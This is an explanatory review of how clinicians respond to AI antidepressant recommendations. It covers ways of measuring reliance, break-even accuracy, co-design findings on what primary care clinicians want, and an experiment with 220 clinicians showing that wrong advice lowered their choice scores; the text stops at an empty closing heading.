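# How Clinicians Use AI Recommendations: Interface Requests and Responses to Correct and Wrong Advice, with Antidepressant Choice as the Main Example

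## Clinical decision support, the choice of an antidepressant, and how reliance is measured

A clinical decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient, but the clinician makes the decision. Hospitals and clinics use these tools to flag suspicious areas on scans, warn of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), list possible diagnoses and suggest drugs. Some tools follow rules written by specialists, and others use machine-learning models, which find patterns in the records of past patients. Researchers have worked on them for decades, with modest results in practice. *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that most tools fail once deployed, usually because they fit badly into clinical work and seldom because they perform badly.

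A decision support tool can help patients only through the decisions clinicians make. Clinicians may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so a model's accuracy does not determine how accurate its users' decisions will be. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that researchers should measure clinicians' performance directly, with and without the tool. This requires a way to tell good advice from bad, which is unusually difficult for antidepressant choice.

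### What a tool takes in and what it shows

Most of the input to clinical decision support software is already in the patient's chart. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. Its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists demographic details, symptoms, certain test results and discharge summaries, along with general sources such as treatment guidelines, published studies and drug labels. Software that uses this material can fall outside the rules for medical devices if it supports a professional's judgment without directing it and lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses a scan or an ECG trace is still a device.

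Outputs differ in how much work they leave to the clinician. One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The clinician still has to decide what to do about that risk. Another program recommends a specific antibiotic for the clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

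A typical prediction in depression care is the dropout score, the predicted risk that a patient will stop treatment early. *Predicting treatment dropout after antidepressant initiation* (Pradier, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) studied such predictions in the health records of 51,683 patients. The score's meaning depends on how its developers defined dropout. *Development and validation of a meta-learner*, a study of British primary care records, counted every patient who stopped fluoxetine within 60 days, including those who had switched to another antidepressant or started an additional one. A clinician would therefore be wrong to read a high score of this kind as a prediction that the patient will stop coming.

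A score for the patient as a whole also does not show which drug to prescribe. One primary care clinician told Jacobs and colleagues of wondering what to do differently if the score were higher or lower. Developers can add prescribing rules to produce a recommendation. The prototype in that study used rules from two psychopharmacologists (specialists in psychiatric drugs), such as favouring mirtazapine for a patient with anxiety and bupropion for one with poor concentration. Developers can also compute a separate prediction for each drug and sort the results. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder* describes such a model, built on Taiwanese claims data, that sorts drug regimens by their probability of failure so that a physician can choose one with a low probability. The study estimated 8 to 18% fewer treatment failures, but it used existing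 records to imitate trials. Unlike prediction alone, sorting also requires the assumption that patients on a drug did well because of the drug, and not because doctors tended to give it to patients who would have done well anyway.

### Why antidepressant choice is a hard test

Major depressive disorder involves depressed mood or loss of interest in daily activities, with changes in sleep, energy, appetite and concentration and sometimes thoughts of suicide. More than 15% of people in the United States have it at some point in their lives, according to Jacobs and colleagues. A widely used Canadian guideline sorts 25 antidepressants into first-, second- and third-line treatments, which helps clinicians decide roughly where to begin but gives little help in choosing within a line. According to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health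 records*, the American Psychiatric Association's guideline suggests four classes of drug for the first attempt, and average response rates are similar across classes. The drugs differ more in how well patients tolerate them, so the choice depends largely on side effects, other illnesses and what the individual patient can put up with.

In practice, clinicians prescribe a drug and wait to see whether it works. Its effect may not show for 4 to 12 weeks. The systematic review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* reports a response rate of about 42 to 53% for this approach. Jacobs and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of patients do not reach remission even after four drugs, which at 4 to 12 weeks each would take 16 to 48 weeks. Much of this prescribing happens in primary care, where US visits average 20 minutes and clinicians' training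 in antidepressants varies widely.

The hardest problem for researchers is that nobody knows which antidepressant is best for a particular patient. A patient's record shows what happened on the drug they took, but not what would have happened on the other 24. Even if the patient recovered, another drug might have worked sooner, or the depression might have gone away without treatment.

Experimenters get around this by using expert consensus, the ratings of a panel of specialists, as the standard for a good choice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an experiment with 220 clinicians. They wrote five vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical patients, and asked five academic psychopharmacologists with an average of 26 years in practice to rate 24 antidepressants for each one. A rating of 1 meant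 a best choice, 0.5 a fair choice and 0 a worst choice. Each drug's score was the most common of its five ratings, and clinicians received the score of the drug they picked.

This scoring makes the experiment possible, but it can hide disagreement among the experts. Because it uses the most common rating, a drug that three experts rate 1 and two rate 0 scores the same as a drug that all five rate 1, although their averages would be 0.6 and 1. Ratings that split two, two and one have no single most common value. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that a case often has several reasonable treatments, and all of their experts came from the northeastern United States, so a low score could reflect either a poor choice or a different school of prescribing. This affects comparisons between clinicians' scores with and without advice less than it affects the absolute scores, because the same ratings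 apply in both conditions. No expert panel can show that the patient would have recovered on the drug it rated highest.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

In an invented example, a patient with depression also has hypertensive heart disease, which makes venlafaxine less suitable, and an expert panel prefers mirtazapine. Dr Lee would prescribe mirtazapine if she were deciding alone, but the tool recommends venlafaxine and she switches. This is overreliance, because she followed a wrong recommendation when she would have decided better by herself. If she instead leans towards venlafaxine and stays with it after the tool recommends mirtazapine, this is underreliance, because she rejected a correct recommendation that would have improved her decision.

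Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion while underweighting evidence against it. Sánchez traces the idea to aviation research. It could explain why Dr Lee gave up mirtazapine, if she had seen the heart disease in the chart and let the recommendation outweigh it. She might also have switched because she was unsure of her own knowledge and reasonably assumed that the software had more. The prescription is the same either way, so counting wrong prescriptions in an experiment measures overreliance without showing its cause. The EU's AI Act blurs the distinction between automation bias and overreliance, because automation bias in the European Commission's *Article 14* text covers both "automatically relying" and "over-relying" on a system's output.

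Whether a decision counts as overreliance depends on what the clinician would have done without the tool, and researchers differ over whether to record that. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two common ways of measuring reliance, each used in 10 of them. The older method uses only the advice and the final decision. The newer one also uses the person's first decision, and includes only cases in which either that decision or the advice was correct, but not both.

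| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
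| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

If Dr Lee had already wanted venlafaxine before the tool recommended it, the older method would attribute her error to the tool's influence, even though she would have made it anyway. The newer method avoids this but requires her to commit to a choice before she sees the advice, which may not happen in a busy clinic. The table also allows for only one wrong choice. With 24 antidepressants, her first choice, the tool's advice and her final choice could be three different poor drugs, and it would be odd to say that she had relied on advice she did not follow.

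### Trust, agreement and decision quality

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with rating scales, whereas reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the two are only loosely linked, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A clinician may distrust a tool but follow it at the end of a long day, or trust it but rarely use it. Other ratings can't stand in for behavior either. In the experiment with 220 clinicians, confidence did not differ significantly between conditions, even where accuracy did.

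Agreement rates do not separate good decisions from bad. Suppose a tool recommends the right drug in 70 of 100 cases. One clinician accepts all 70 correct recommendations and replaces the 30 wrong ones with the right drug. Another accepts all 30 wrong recommendations and 40 of the correct ones, and replaces the remaining 30 with a worse drug. Both agree with the tool 70% of the time, but the first gets all 100 cases right and the second gets 40. Counting how often people change their minds after seeing advice has a similar problem, because a change can be for better or worse.

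Decision quality, the share of good final choices or the average score, comes closest to measuring what matters for the patient, but it may not show how the clinician reached those choices. If 70 of 100 recommendations are correct, a clinician who accepts them all without reading the chart gets 70 right. If she would have scored 60 unaided, the tool looks like a success even though she exercised no judgment. Researchers therefore often report decision quality separately for correct and incorrect advice. Most of their experience with these measures comes from outside medicine, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices.

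### Break-even accuracy

Separate scores for correct and incorrect advice also make it possible to calculate how accurate a tool must be before it helps. Let B be the clinician's baseline, the accuracy on the same kind of case without any recommendation. Let C be accuracy when the advice is correct, W accuracy when it is wrong, and p the share of advice that is correct. Over many cases the clinician with the tool scores

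pC + (1 − p)W.

The tool helps if this exceeds B. Subtracting W from both sides gives p(C − W) > B − W, and if C is greater than W, dividing by C − W gives

p > (B − W) / (C − W).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. In an invented example, clinicians get 60% of cases right on their own, 70% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. The break-even accuracy is then (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), or 75%. The clinicians' accuracy rises to 62% with a tool that is right 80% of the time, but falls to 58% with one that is right 70% of the time, even though that tool alone is ten points more accurate than the clinicians alone.

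Correct advice raises these clinicians' accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, so they need three correct recommendations for every wrong one to match their baseline. A designer can improve the result without changing the model. If a different interface helped clinicians catch more errors and raised W from 30% to 50%, with C unchanged, the tool's break-even accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%. If correct advice brought no gain, so that C equalled B, and wrong advice still did harm, even a perfect tool could only match the baseline.

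The formula assumes that B is the same for cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong. The true threshold is lower if the tool fails mainly on cases that clinicians also find hard, because they have less to lose from its errors, and higher if it fails on cases they would have found easy. C and W may also change with p, since people who repeatedly catch a tool's errors may stop following its advice. An average also treats all mistakes with the same score alike, whether the patient ends up with a dry mouth or a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

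### The argument against the usual yardsticks

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper from Carnegie Mellon University, that evaluations based on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP) measure too little. They say these evaluations assume that the AI answers the same question as the clinician, who then accepts or rejects its output. In practice, clinicians may take part of a recommendation and leave the rest. A tool that gets attention in an experiment may be useless in a clinic if its advice appears after the doctor has entered the order. Clinicians may also find unplanned uses for a tool, such as showing its explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

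Their objection to the study of wrong advice applies most directly to antidepressants, and they cite the experiment with 220 clinicians as an example. The software usually handles only part of what the clinician is trying to achieve, and a wrong answer to that part may still prompt something useful, such as a test or an earlier follow-up visit. A patient who takes the panel's second choice of drug and gets a phone call after two weeks could well do better than one who takes its first choice and hears nothing for six weeks. An experiment that records only the name of the drug would miss this benefit. It would also miss unnecessary tests and time lost to a bad suggestion, so the omission does not show that such experiments exaggerate the harm. Their point that reliance is rarely all-or-nothing applies less to antidepressant choice than to the dose of an infusion, because a prescription has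 to name a drug.

Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon these measures, but they ask researchers to decide which behaviour matters and then build the most realistic setting they can for observing it. For instance, radiologists could write a free-text report, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. They also warn that clinicians may treat the same kind of software as an assistant, an expert colleague, a reference manual or an alarm, and that a finding about one of these roles may not hold for another.

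## What primary care clinicians asked of an antidepressant tool

The research group that ran the experiment with 220 clinicians also asked primary care clinicians what they would want from an antidepressant tool. Jacobs and colleagues say they asked partly because the experiment's recommendations had not made clinicians' choices more accurate. They used co-design, in which future users comment on early versions of a product and the designers change it in response. Ten clinicians discussed a rough prototype, the team rebuilt it, and eight clinicians tried the new version. Four of the 14 participants took part in both rounds.

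The team recruited all participants through the email list of one large academic medical center. The first ten, who were six physicians, three residents (doctors still in training) and a nurse practitioner, had prescribed antidepressants for an average of 12.5 years. The eight in the second round averaged 9.4 years, but one had 41 years of experience and five had two years or less. Much of the feedback on the rebuilt version therefore came from people early in their careers, who may welcome guidance more than senior colleagues do.

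Each session was a 30-minute Zoom call. In the first round, the clinicians spent half of that time discussing how they already chose drugs. Many said they knew little about antidepressants other than selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most commonly prescribed class. They had few ideas about what to try when an SSRI failed, and they struggled to get patients an appointment with a psychopharmacologist. They wanted guidance mainly on second- and third-line drugs. They also often saw patients who had stopped their medication because of stigma, side effects or lack of benefit.

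### The first prototype and the reactions to it

The prototype described a fictional patient and displayed two scores. The stability score was the probability that the patient would stay on the same drug for at least three months. The dropout score counted only patients who stopped treatment while remaining in the same health system. As a feature-based explanation, a chart listed the codes in the patient's health record that contributed to each score. The last part applied the two psychopharmacologists' prescribing rules to the record and marked drugs as favorable or unfavorable for this patient.

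Clinicians liked the dropout score because several could name ways to respond to a high one. One would involve more of the care team and have a colleague call the patient after two weeks, instead of waiting six weeks for the next appointment. Another said the clinic's pharmacists sometimes already followed up by phone and adjusted doses. Participants suggested adding behavioral therapy, increasing the dose more slowly and seeing the patient sooner. The clinic already had the staff and procedures for all of this.

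The stability score worried some clinicians because a high score seemed to mean the patient needed less care. One would see the patient after four to six weeks whatever the score, but might then space later visits further apart. Another feared that a supposedly stable patient would put up with side effects at home and not call. The score's definition of stability supports this concern. In *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability*, Hughes, Pradier and colleagues (2020) counted a regimen as stable if a clinician continued the same prescription for at least 90 days. Of the 81,630 adults in their data, 55,303 met that definition, which would also count a patient who kept renewing a prescription while still depressed.

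Overestimating a patient's risk of dropping out leads the clinic to make an unnecessary phone call, while a stability score that is too high may delay help for a patient who is getting worse. Hughes and colleagues found that models built for particular drugs predicted stability no better than general models did, so the prototype's drug advice had to come from the experts' rules.

Participants mostly found the feature charts unnecessary. One said the listed features felt "a little random" and did not see how they would change the treatment. In a 20-minute appointment, a clinician has to cover the patient's history, symptoms and preferences, which leaves little time to study a chart about the software. The charts also listed correlations, so a record of missed appointments, for instance, might predict dropout even though the clinician can't tell from it why the patient missed them. These were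 opinions about usefulness. The experiment with 220 clinicians separately measured how feature-based explanations affected drug choices.

Clinicians liked the drug rules, both as a reminder of side effects and as something to show the patient. One imagined offering a patient two drugs that were probably equally effective but had different side effects. Participants wanted to see all the suitable drugs together, but the prototype made them search for one at a time.

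### What the team changed

All ten clinicians said they chose an antidepressant together with the patient, but health records do not include patients' preferences. The team therefore made the list of conditions editable. If a patient complained of fatigue, the clinician could select it, and the tool would favor drugs that suited a tired patient and did not conflict with the patient's other conditions. Hovering over a drug showed all of its rules, including possible side effects. One second-round participant added poor concentration, saw that the tool still favored bupropion, and called this kind of editing "super helpful". PETRUSHKA, an antidepressant tool that researchers have since tried with patients, also uses patients' preferences.

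A list of conditions can express preferences only roughly, because it records whether each condition is present but not how strong a preference is. A patient might accept a little weight gain to avoid sexual side effects, but not a lot. The prototype had no way to record that trade-off.

Clinicians also wanted predictions to come with next steps. For patients in the top quarter of predicted dropout risk, the new version listed the three responses the first group had suggested. It also included a graph of dropout risk across all patients, because the team's clinical collaborators found a single probability hard to interpret. A hypothetical 30% risk would be high if most patients were at 10%, but low if most were at 50%. For the drug recommendations, the team adopted a grid that put the antidepressants side by side, like a public reference table the clinicians already used.

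Participants said the suggested steps matched what they already did for patients they were worried about. One thought that knowing in advance whom to follow closely was probably the biggest help such a tool could give. The cutoff may cause trouble in a busy clinic because it is set to flag about one patient in four. Psychiatric Times' *What Designing AI Taught Me About Why Psychiatrists Ignore It* (2026), a commentary by a psychiatry resident, describes clinicians who stop reading suicide-risk flags when a quarter of the patients on an inpatient unit have one. That is one doctor's opinion about a different setting. A primary care clinic would also need enough staff to make the extra calls.

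The third change concerned trust, which participants rarely brought up themselves. When asked, they said they had no time during a visit to decide whether to believe a particular prediction. They expected to decide once whether the tool was any good, based on randomized trials, their colleagues' experience or the backing of a major medical society. The team replaced the feature charts with a link, labeled "how dropout is calculated", to a page listing the steps taken to validate the model. The second group was interested in this. The participant with 41 years of experience wanted a trial showing that patients responded better, kept taking their medication or had fewer side effects, which accurate predictions on old records could not show.

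Deciding once whether to trust a tool saves time, but Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that helps on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. They argue that if clinicians do not examine each prediction, someone has to establish beforehand when the tool is likely to fail and when it should perhaps show nothing.

The second group also wanted to go straight from a recommended drug to its prescribing information. One clinician asked for a printable handout to remind the patient why they had chosen the drug and which side effects to expect, since this clinician often wrote those notes by hand. Others wanted to enter pregnancy and suicidality, which affect the choice of drug. Without a field for pregnancy, the tool would give a pregnant patient the same recommendations as an otherwise identical patient who wasn't pregnant, and the clinician would have to notice the problem.

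### When the output surprised the clinicians

The fourth request emerged only in the second round, when the tool's output did not match what clinicians expected. The fictional patient had already tried one SSRI without success, and the tool gave her a high dropout risk. One participant associated dropout with substance abuse or bipolar disorder, could not see why an apparently healthy middle-aged woman scored so high, and wondered who would be low-risk if she was not. Another asked whether she was likely to stop because of side effects or because the drug would not work. The score did not distinguish between these reasons, though a clinician might respond to side effects with a lower dose and to a lack of benefit with a different drug.

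The drug advice also surprised a participant with two years' experience, who saw nortriptyline, one of an older class of drugs called tricyclics, among the suggestions. This clinician did not usually consider it even as a third-line drug unless the patient had another condition that tricyclics treat. A recommendation like that would make the clinician "take a step back" and check whether the patient had pain or severe migraines. But Jacobs and colleagues report that unexpected output more often confused clinicians, who then abandoned it.

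This is a bigger problem than an awkward chart or a missing link, because a tool can change a prescription only by recommending something the clinician was not already going to prescribe. A clinician who ignores every surprising recommendation will do as well without the tool as with it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, describes doctors who were comfortable with a psychiatric decision tool partly because its recommendations "never surprised" them. Such recommendations may be good for trust, but they probably change few decisions.

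The co-design study cannot show whether rejecting nortriptyline would have been underreliance or good judgment. The patient was fictional, and the researchers did not score the drugs against expert consensus as they had in the experiment.

### Contrastive explanations

Jacobs and colleagues propose that the tool explain a recommendation only when the clinician asks, by comparing it with clinical guidelines. This is a contrastive explanation, which gives reasons for choosing one drug over another, whereas a feature-based explanation covers only the recommended drug. Guidelines are convenient for comparison because clinicians know them and developers can encode them in software.

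In an invented example, the tool might show that the guideline normally ranks another drug above nortriptyline, but that this patient has already tried an SSRI and has migraines, which nortriptyline might also help. The clinician could check both facts about the patient quickly. If the migraine diagnosis was a coding error, the clinician would have a good reason to reject the advice.

The researchers did not build or test such an explanation. Their paper lists comparison with existing standards of care among the things clinicians wanted, but none of the clinicians it quotes asks for a comparison with a guideline. The quoted clinicians ask what caused a prediction or wonder whether a drug makes sense. The researchers came up with the comparison as a solution to the clinicians' problem.

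The proposal has some gaps. The Canadian guideline provides a contrast when a tool recommends a third-line drug before a first-line one, but very little when both drugs are first-line. Clinicians also see an on-demand explanation only if they are suspicious enough to ask for it. If Dr Lee had already planned to prescribe venlafaxine and the tool wrongly recommended it, she would have no reason to open the explanation.

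Some of the same researchers later tested contrastive explanations outside medicine. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people chose exercises for others in an online experiment. The software predicted each participant's likely choice and explained only how the AI's choice differed from it. People who saw these explanations became better at the task without the AI than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

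In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants learned more when the software compared its choice with a typical person's predicted choice than with a random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant. Some participants instead made their own choice first and then saw how the software's differed. They learned as much and decided as accurately, but felt less competent and less in control. The experiment measured learning only over the short term and did not test whether a comparison with guidelines would help a doctor prescribe.

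### Limits of the co-design study

Fourteen volunteers from one academic center cannot represent primary care, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a survey of mental health professionals in several countries, found that 43% were interested in AI support for assessing depression. The co-design study also included no patients, although its participants repeatedly discussed the patient's part in the decision. The researchers planned to work with patients later.

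The team saw the similar feedback in the two rounds as support for their findings, but half of the second group had helped set the requirements in the first round. They also analyzed the second interviews partly with categories from the first. Interviewing eight new clinicians at a different clinic would have provided a stronger check.

The study's main limitation is that participants described what they would do, and nobody treated a patient with the prototype. The study therefore could not show whether a clinician who promised a phone call after two weeks would make it, or whether the changes clinicians liked would lead to better prescriptions.

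### What clinicians said in later studies

Later studies with clinicians support the request for next steps. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in one health system in the American Midwest. The interviews, held in early 2022, covered four hypothetical tools, including one that used genetic information to help choose medication and another that predicted suicide risk. One family doctor wanted the suicide tool to recommend an intervention and list the resources for it, since patients can't follow advice to see a counselor if none is available. The academic clinic in the co-design study had pharmacists and other staff who could call patients. A small practice might not, so its doctors might be unable to carry out a fixed list of next steps.

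Clinicians want to share a tool's output with patients, but for different purposes. Participants in the co-design study wanted patients to have a say in the choice. A family doctor interviewed by Stroud and colleagues would show patients the screen to persuade them to accept more tests or a different drug. *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 US physicians about a drug-recommendation tool for hospitals. Many wanted material to help them explain a treatment to patients, but one preferred not to tell patients about the AI at all, for fear of seeming no better than a computer.

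#### Adjustable recommendations

*Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) tested a more flexible version of the editable list in a small experiment. Twenty-two physicians, 13 of them psychiatrists, chose among five antidepressants for three fictional patients. One display gave each drug's probability of remission and of three side effects. Another combined these probabilities into a ranking, using weights set by three senior psychiatrists. The third ranked the drugs in the same way but let physicians set the weights themselves with sliders. Physicians rated the sliders most useful, at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the fixed weights and 3.27 for the separate probabilities.

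The case of Emma, a patient who is very concerned about sexual side effects, shows how the sliders can change which drug scores higher. Her simulated chance of remission was 46% on sertraline and 39% on bupropion, and her simulated risk of sexual dysfunction was 25% and 5%. If a simplified score adds the chance of remission to w times the chance of avoiding sexual dysfunction, where w is the weight the clinician chooses, sertraline scores 46 + 75w and bupropion scores 39 + 95w. Bupropion scores higher when w is above 0.35, which means that avoiding sexual dysfunction matters more than 35% as much as remission.

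In this small study, physicians changed their initial choice in 6 of 18 decisions (33.3%) with the sliders, 5 of 19 (26.3%) with the separate probabilities and 3 of 19 (15.8%) with the fixed weights. Kleinerman and colleagues had no standard for a good choice, so these figures do not measure decision quality. Physicians spent an average of almost six minutes with the sliders, close to a third of a typical US primary care visit. One primary care physician preferred the fixed weights and questioned the point of AI if doctors had to set the weights themselves.

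#### Guidelines and legal liability

All 19 physicians in the study by Mansi and colleagues wanted to compare the tool's recommendations with trusted sources such as professional guidelines and published trials. This supports a guideline comparison much more directly than the co-design study does. One physician suggested a box at the top of the screen showing standard practice and the strength of the evidence for it, with the AI's suggestion underneath. Some intensive care clinicians treating sepsis also wanted software to present standard treatment plans, according to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026).

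Part of the reason was legal. One physician had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor consulted a colleague, departed from the guidelines and was held liable for the patient's injury. The physician expected courts to treat advice from software the same way. A guideline comparison would therefore protect doctors as well as inform them, and some might use it mainly to stay within the guidelines, even when the tool recommended departing from them for a good reason.

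Guidelines are also less helpful for patients with several illnesses. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 British clinicians, mostly general practitioners, who considered which antidepressant to give a patient with several physical illnesses. Thirteen of the 20 said that caring for such patients often meant working outside guidelines written for a single condition. One described having to weigh depression against kidney failure without a guideline for doing so. A tool that compared its advice only with a depression guideline could make a sensible choice for such a patient look like a mistake.

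Another proposal from the co-design study was to let clinicians record their doubts about a recommendation so that the model could improve. But physicians told Mansi and colleagues that such comments might be used against them in a lawsuit. One said they would email the medical director about an error instead of using the tool's feedback button.

#### Trust and feature lists

The strongest disagreement with the co-design study is about whether to judge a tool once or check each recommendation. The physicians interviewed by Mansi and colleagues wanted to check individual recommendations themselves. All but one said they would read the patient's information, form their own view and consult the guidelines before looking at the AI's recommendation. They may have differed because they were imagining hospital care and the interviews focused on legal concerns. The interviews also lasted about an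 hour, which gave the physicians time to imagine careful checks. Neither study observed what clinicians do under time pressure.

Two findings fit the idea of explanations on demand, a middle position between checking everything and deciding once. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found that Australian intensive care clinicians valued explanations when a tool was new or a case was unfamiliar, and needed them less as they gained experience with the tool. Heart surgery staff in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* preferred optional recommendations that did not interrupt them.

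Clinicians in another study found a list of risk factors more useful than the primary care clinicians found a chart of record codes. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied 16 kidney and obstetric clinicians using a system that predicts patients' risks. The clinicians compared the system's list of risk factors with their own reasoning. They could also open any item to see how it had changed over time, which may explain why they found the list more useful. Like the primary care clinicians, they wanted suggested next steps, such as follow-up tests, and they asked for links to guidelines when a finding was surprising. The system made them more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

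## How 220 clinicians responded to correct and wrong antidepressant recommendations

Before the co-design study, which recorded clinicians' opinions of a tool, Jacobs and colleagues ran an experiment that measured which drugs clinicians chose with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. It took place online on August 17 and 18, 2019. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a working model, which let them control how often the advice was wrong.

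The researchers kept 220 of the 240 people who completed the experiment. They excluded anyone who had prescribed antidepressants for less than a year, gave no medical specialty or worked outside the United States. The 220 included 195 psychiatrists, 18 primary care clinicians and 7 people from other specialties. Half had prescribed antidepressants for ten years or more. The results therefore describe mostly specialists, unlike those of the co-design study.

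### The design

Each clinician saw 17 scenarios in random order. Five were baselines, which showed each of the five vignettes once without a recommendation. The other 12 paired a vignette with a recommendation, which was correct in eight and wrong in four. Every clinician went through every condition, so one with unusual prescribing habits affected the averages for all conditions, not just one.

The researchers divided the 12 scenarios with advice equally among four explanation conditions, so that each condition had two correct recommendations and one wrong one:

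- With no explanation, clinicians saw only the recommended drugs.
- The placebo explanation stated that the recommendations were based on the patient's ICD-9 codes, which are standard codes for diagnoses.
- The feature-based explanation highlighted four items in the patient's medical history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- The heuristic-based explanation listed prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favoring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Two psychopharmacologists had compiled these rules.

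The placebo explanation served the same purpose as a dummy pill in a drug trial. If clinicians had responded to it as they did to the detailed explanations, the presence of an explanation would have mattered more than its content.

After each scenario, clinicians named the drug they would prescribe and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If they had received advice, they also rated how much it helped. Slides from a later talk by Jacobs, *User-Centered Design for Antidepressant Prediction Models*, also list a question about how often the clinician prescribed the chosen drug, but the 2021 paper does not report the answers.

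The paper also omits one of the experiment's original factors. In *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder*, a short workshop paper on the same 220 clinicians, Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues (2019) said they were also comparing recommendations of common drugs (SSRIs) with those of less common ones. In the co-design study, a clinician hesitated over nortriptyline because it was an unusual choice. The missing results could have shown whether clinicians generally resist correct advice when the drug is unfamiliar.

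### One case from start to finish

Each vignette gave the patient's name, age and job, and how long the depression had lasted. It also mentioned one SSRI that had not worked, one condition that should affect the choice of drug and one that should not. In the published example, the relevant condition was hypertensive heart disease. Venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, so the expert panel considered it a poor choice for this patient.

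In the baseline version, the clinician read the vignette and chose a drug. In the version with correct advice, the screen also showed five recommended drugs, with one of the panel's best choices at the top. In the version with wrong advice, the researchers replaced the top drug with venlafaxine and kept the other four, which were reasonable choices.

Clinicians could not tell from the screen that a recommendation was wrong. Every drug had a stability score and a dropout risk score, which for the top drug were always 0.70 to 0.80 and 0.01 to 0.11, respectively. Venlafaxine therefore looked as promising as the correct drug had. To catch the error, the clinician had to connect the heart disease in the vignette with the drug's effect on blood pressure. Jacobs's slides give two more examples of wrong advice: mirtazapine, which is sedating, for a patient with fatigue, and bupropion for a patient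 with suicidal thoughts, who needs a drug that is safer in overdose.

Clinicians who prescribed venlafaxine scored 0, and those who prescribed any other drug received its panel score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A clinician who distrusted the top recommendation could still score points by choosing another drug from the list. This scoring partly answers Sivaraman and colleagues' objection that experiments treat reliance as accepting or rejecting advice, because the score depended on the drug prescribed, not on whether it matched the recommendation.

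Clinicians saw the advice together with the vignette, so the researchers had no record of what each clinician would have chosen without the advice. The experiment can therefore show overreliance only as a drop in the average score, not in individual decisions.

### What the advice changed

The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, because eight of its 12 top recommendations were worth 1 point and the other four were worth 0. The clinicians scored much lower, whether or not they saw its recommendations.

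| Condition | Average score | Confidence (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 | 3.67 | – |
| Correct advice | 0.384 | 3.65 | 3.52 |
| Wrong advice | 0.299 | 3.62 | 3.40 |
| All advice combined | 0.356 | – | – |

Wrong advice lowered the average score by 0.058 (p = 0.0018), a statistically significant but small effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Correct advice raised the score by 0.027, which was not significant (p = 0.366). Over all 12 scenarios with advice, the two effects canceled out.

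The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from correct advice. The researchers calculated that they had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but the observed gain was about 0.07 standard deviations. Combining the published margins of error gives a rough 95% interval for the gain of −0.004 to 0.058. Correct advice may therefore have had no effect, or its benefit may have been as large as the harm from wrong advice.

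Clinicians' confidence barely changed (p = 0.133), even when wrong advice had made their choices worse. They found wrong advice slightly less helpful, by 0.12 points on the five-point scale. In the workshop paper, Jacobs and colleagues took this as a sign that participants noticed a difference between good and bad recommendations. Even if they did, wrong advice still lowered their scores.

Jacobs and colleagues compare the clinicians with the simulated system to challenge the assumption that a clinician with a machine-learning tool will do better than either one alone. This comparison needs more caution because they set the system's score themselves when they decided how many recommendations would be wrong, and the panel that marked the clinicians' answers also supplied the correct advice. The comparison shows that clinicians missed most of the improvement that the recommendations could have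 given them, but it does not show that any real software chooses antidepressants better than a psychiatrist.

### From best choices to poor ones

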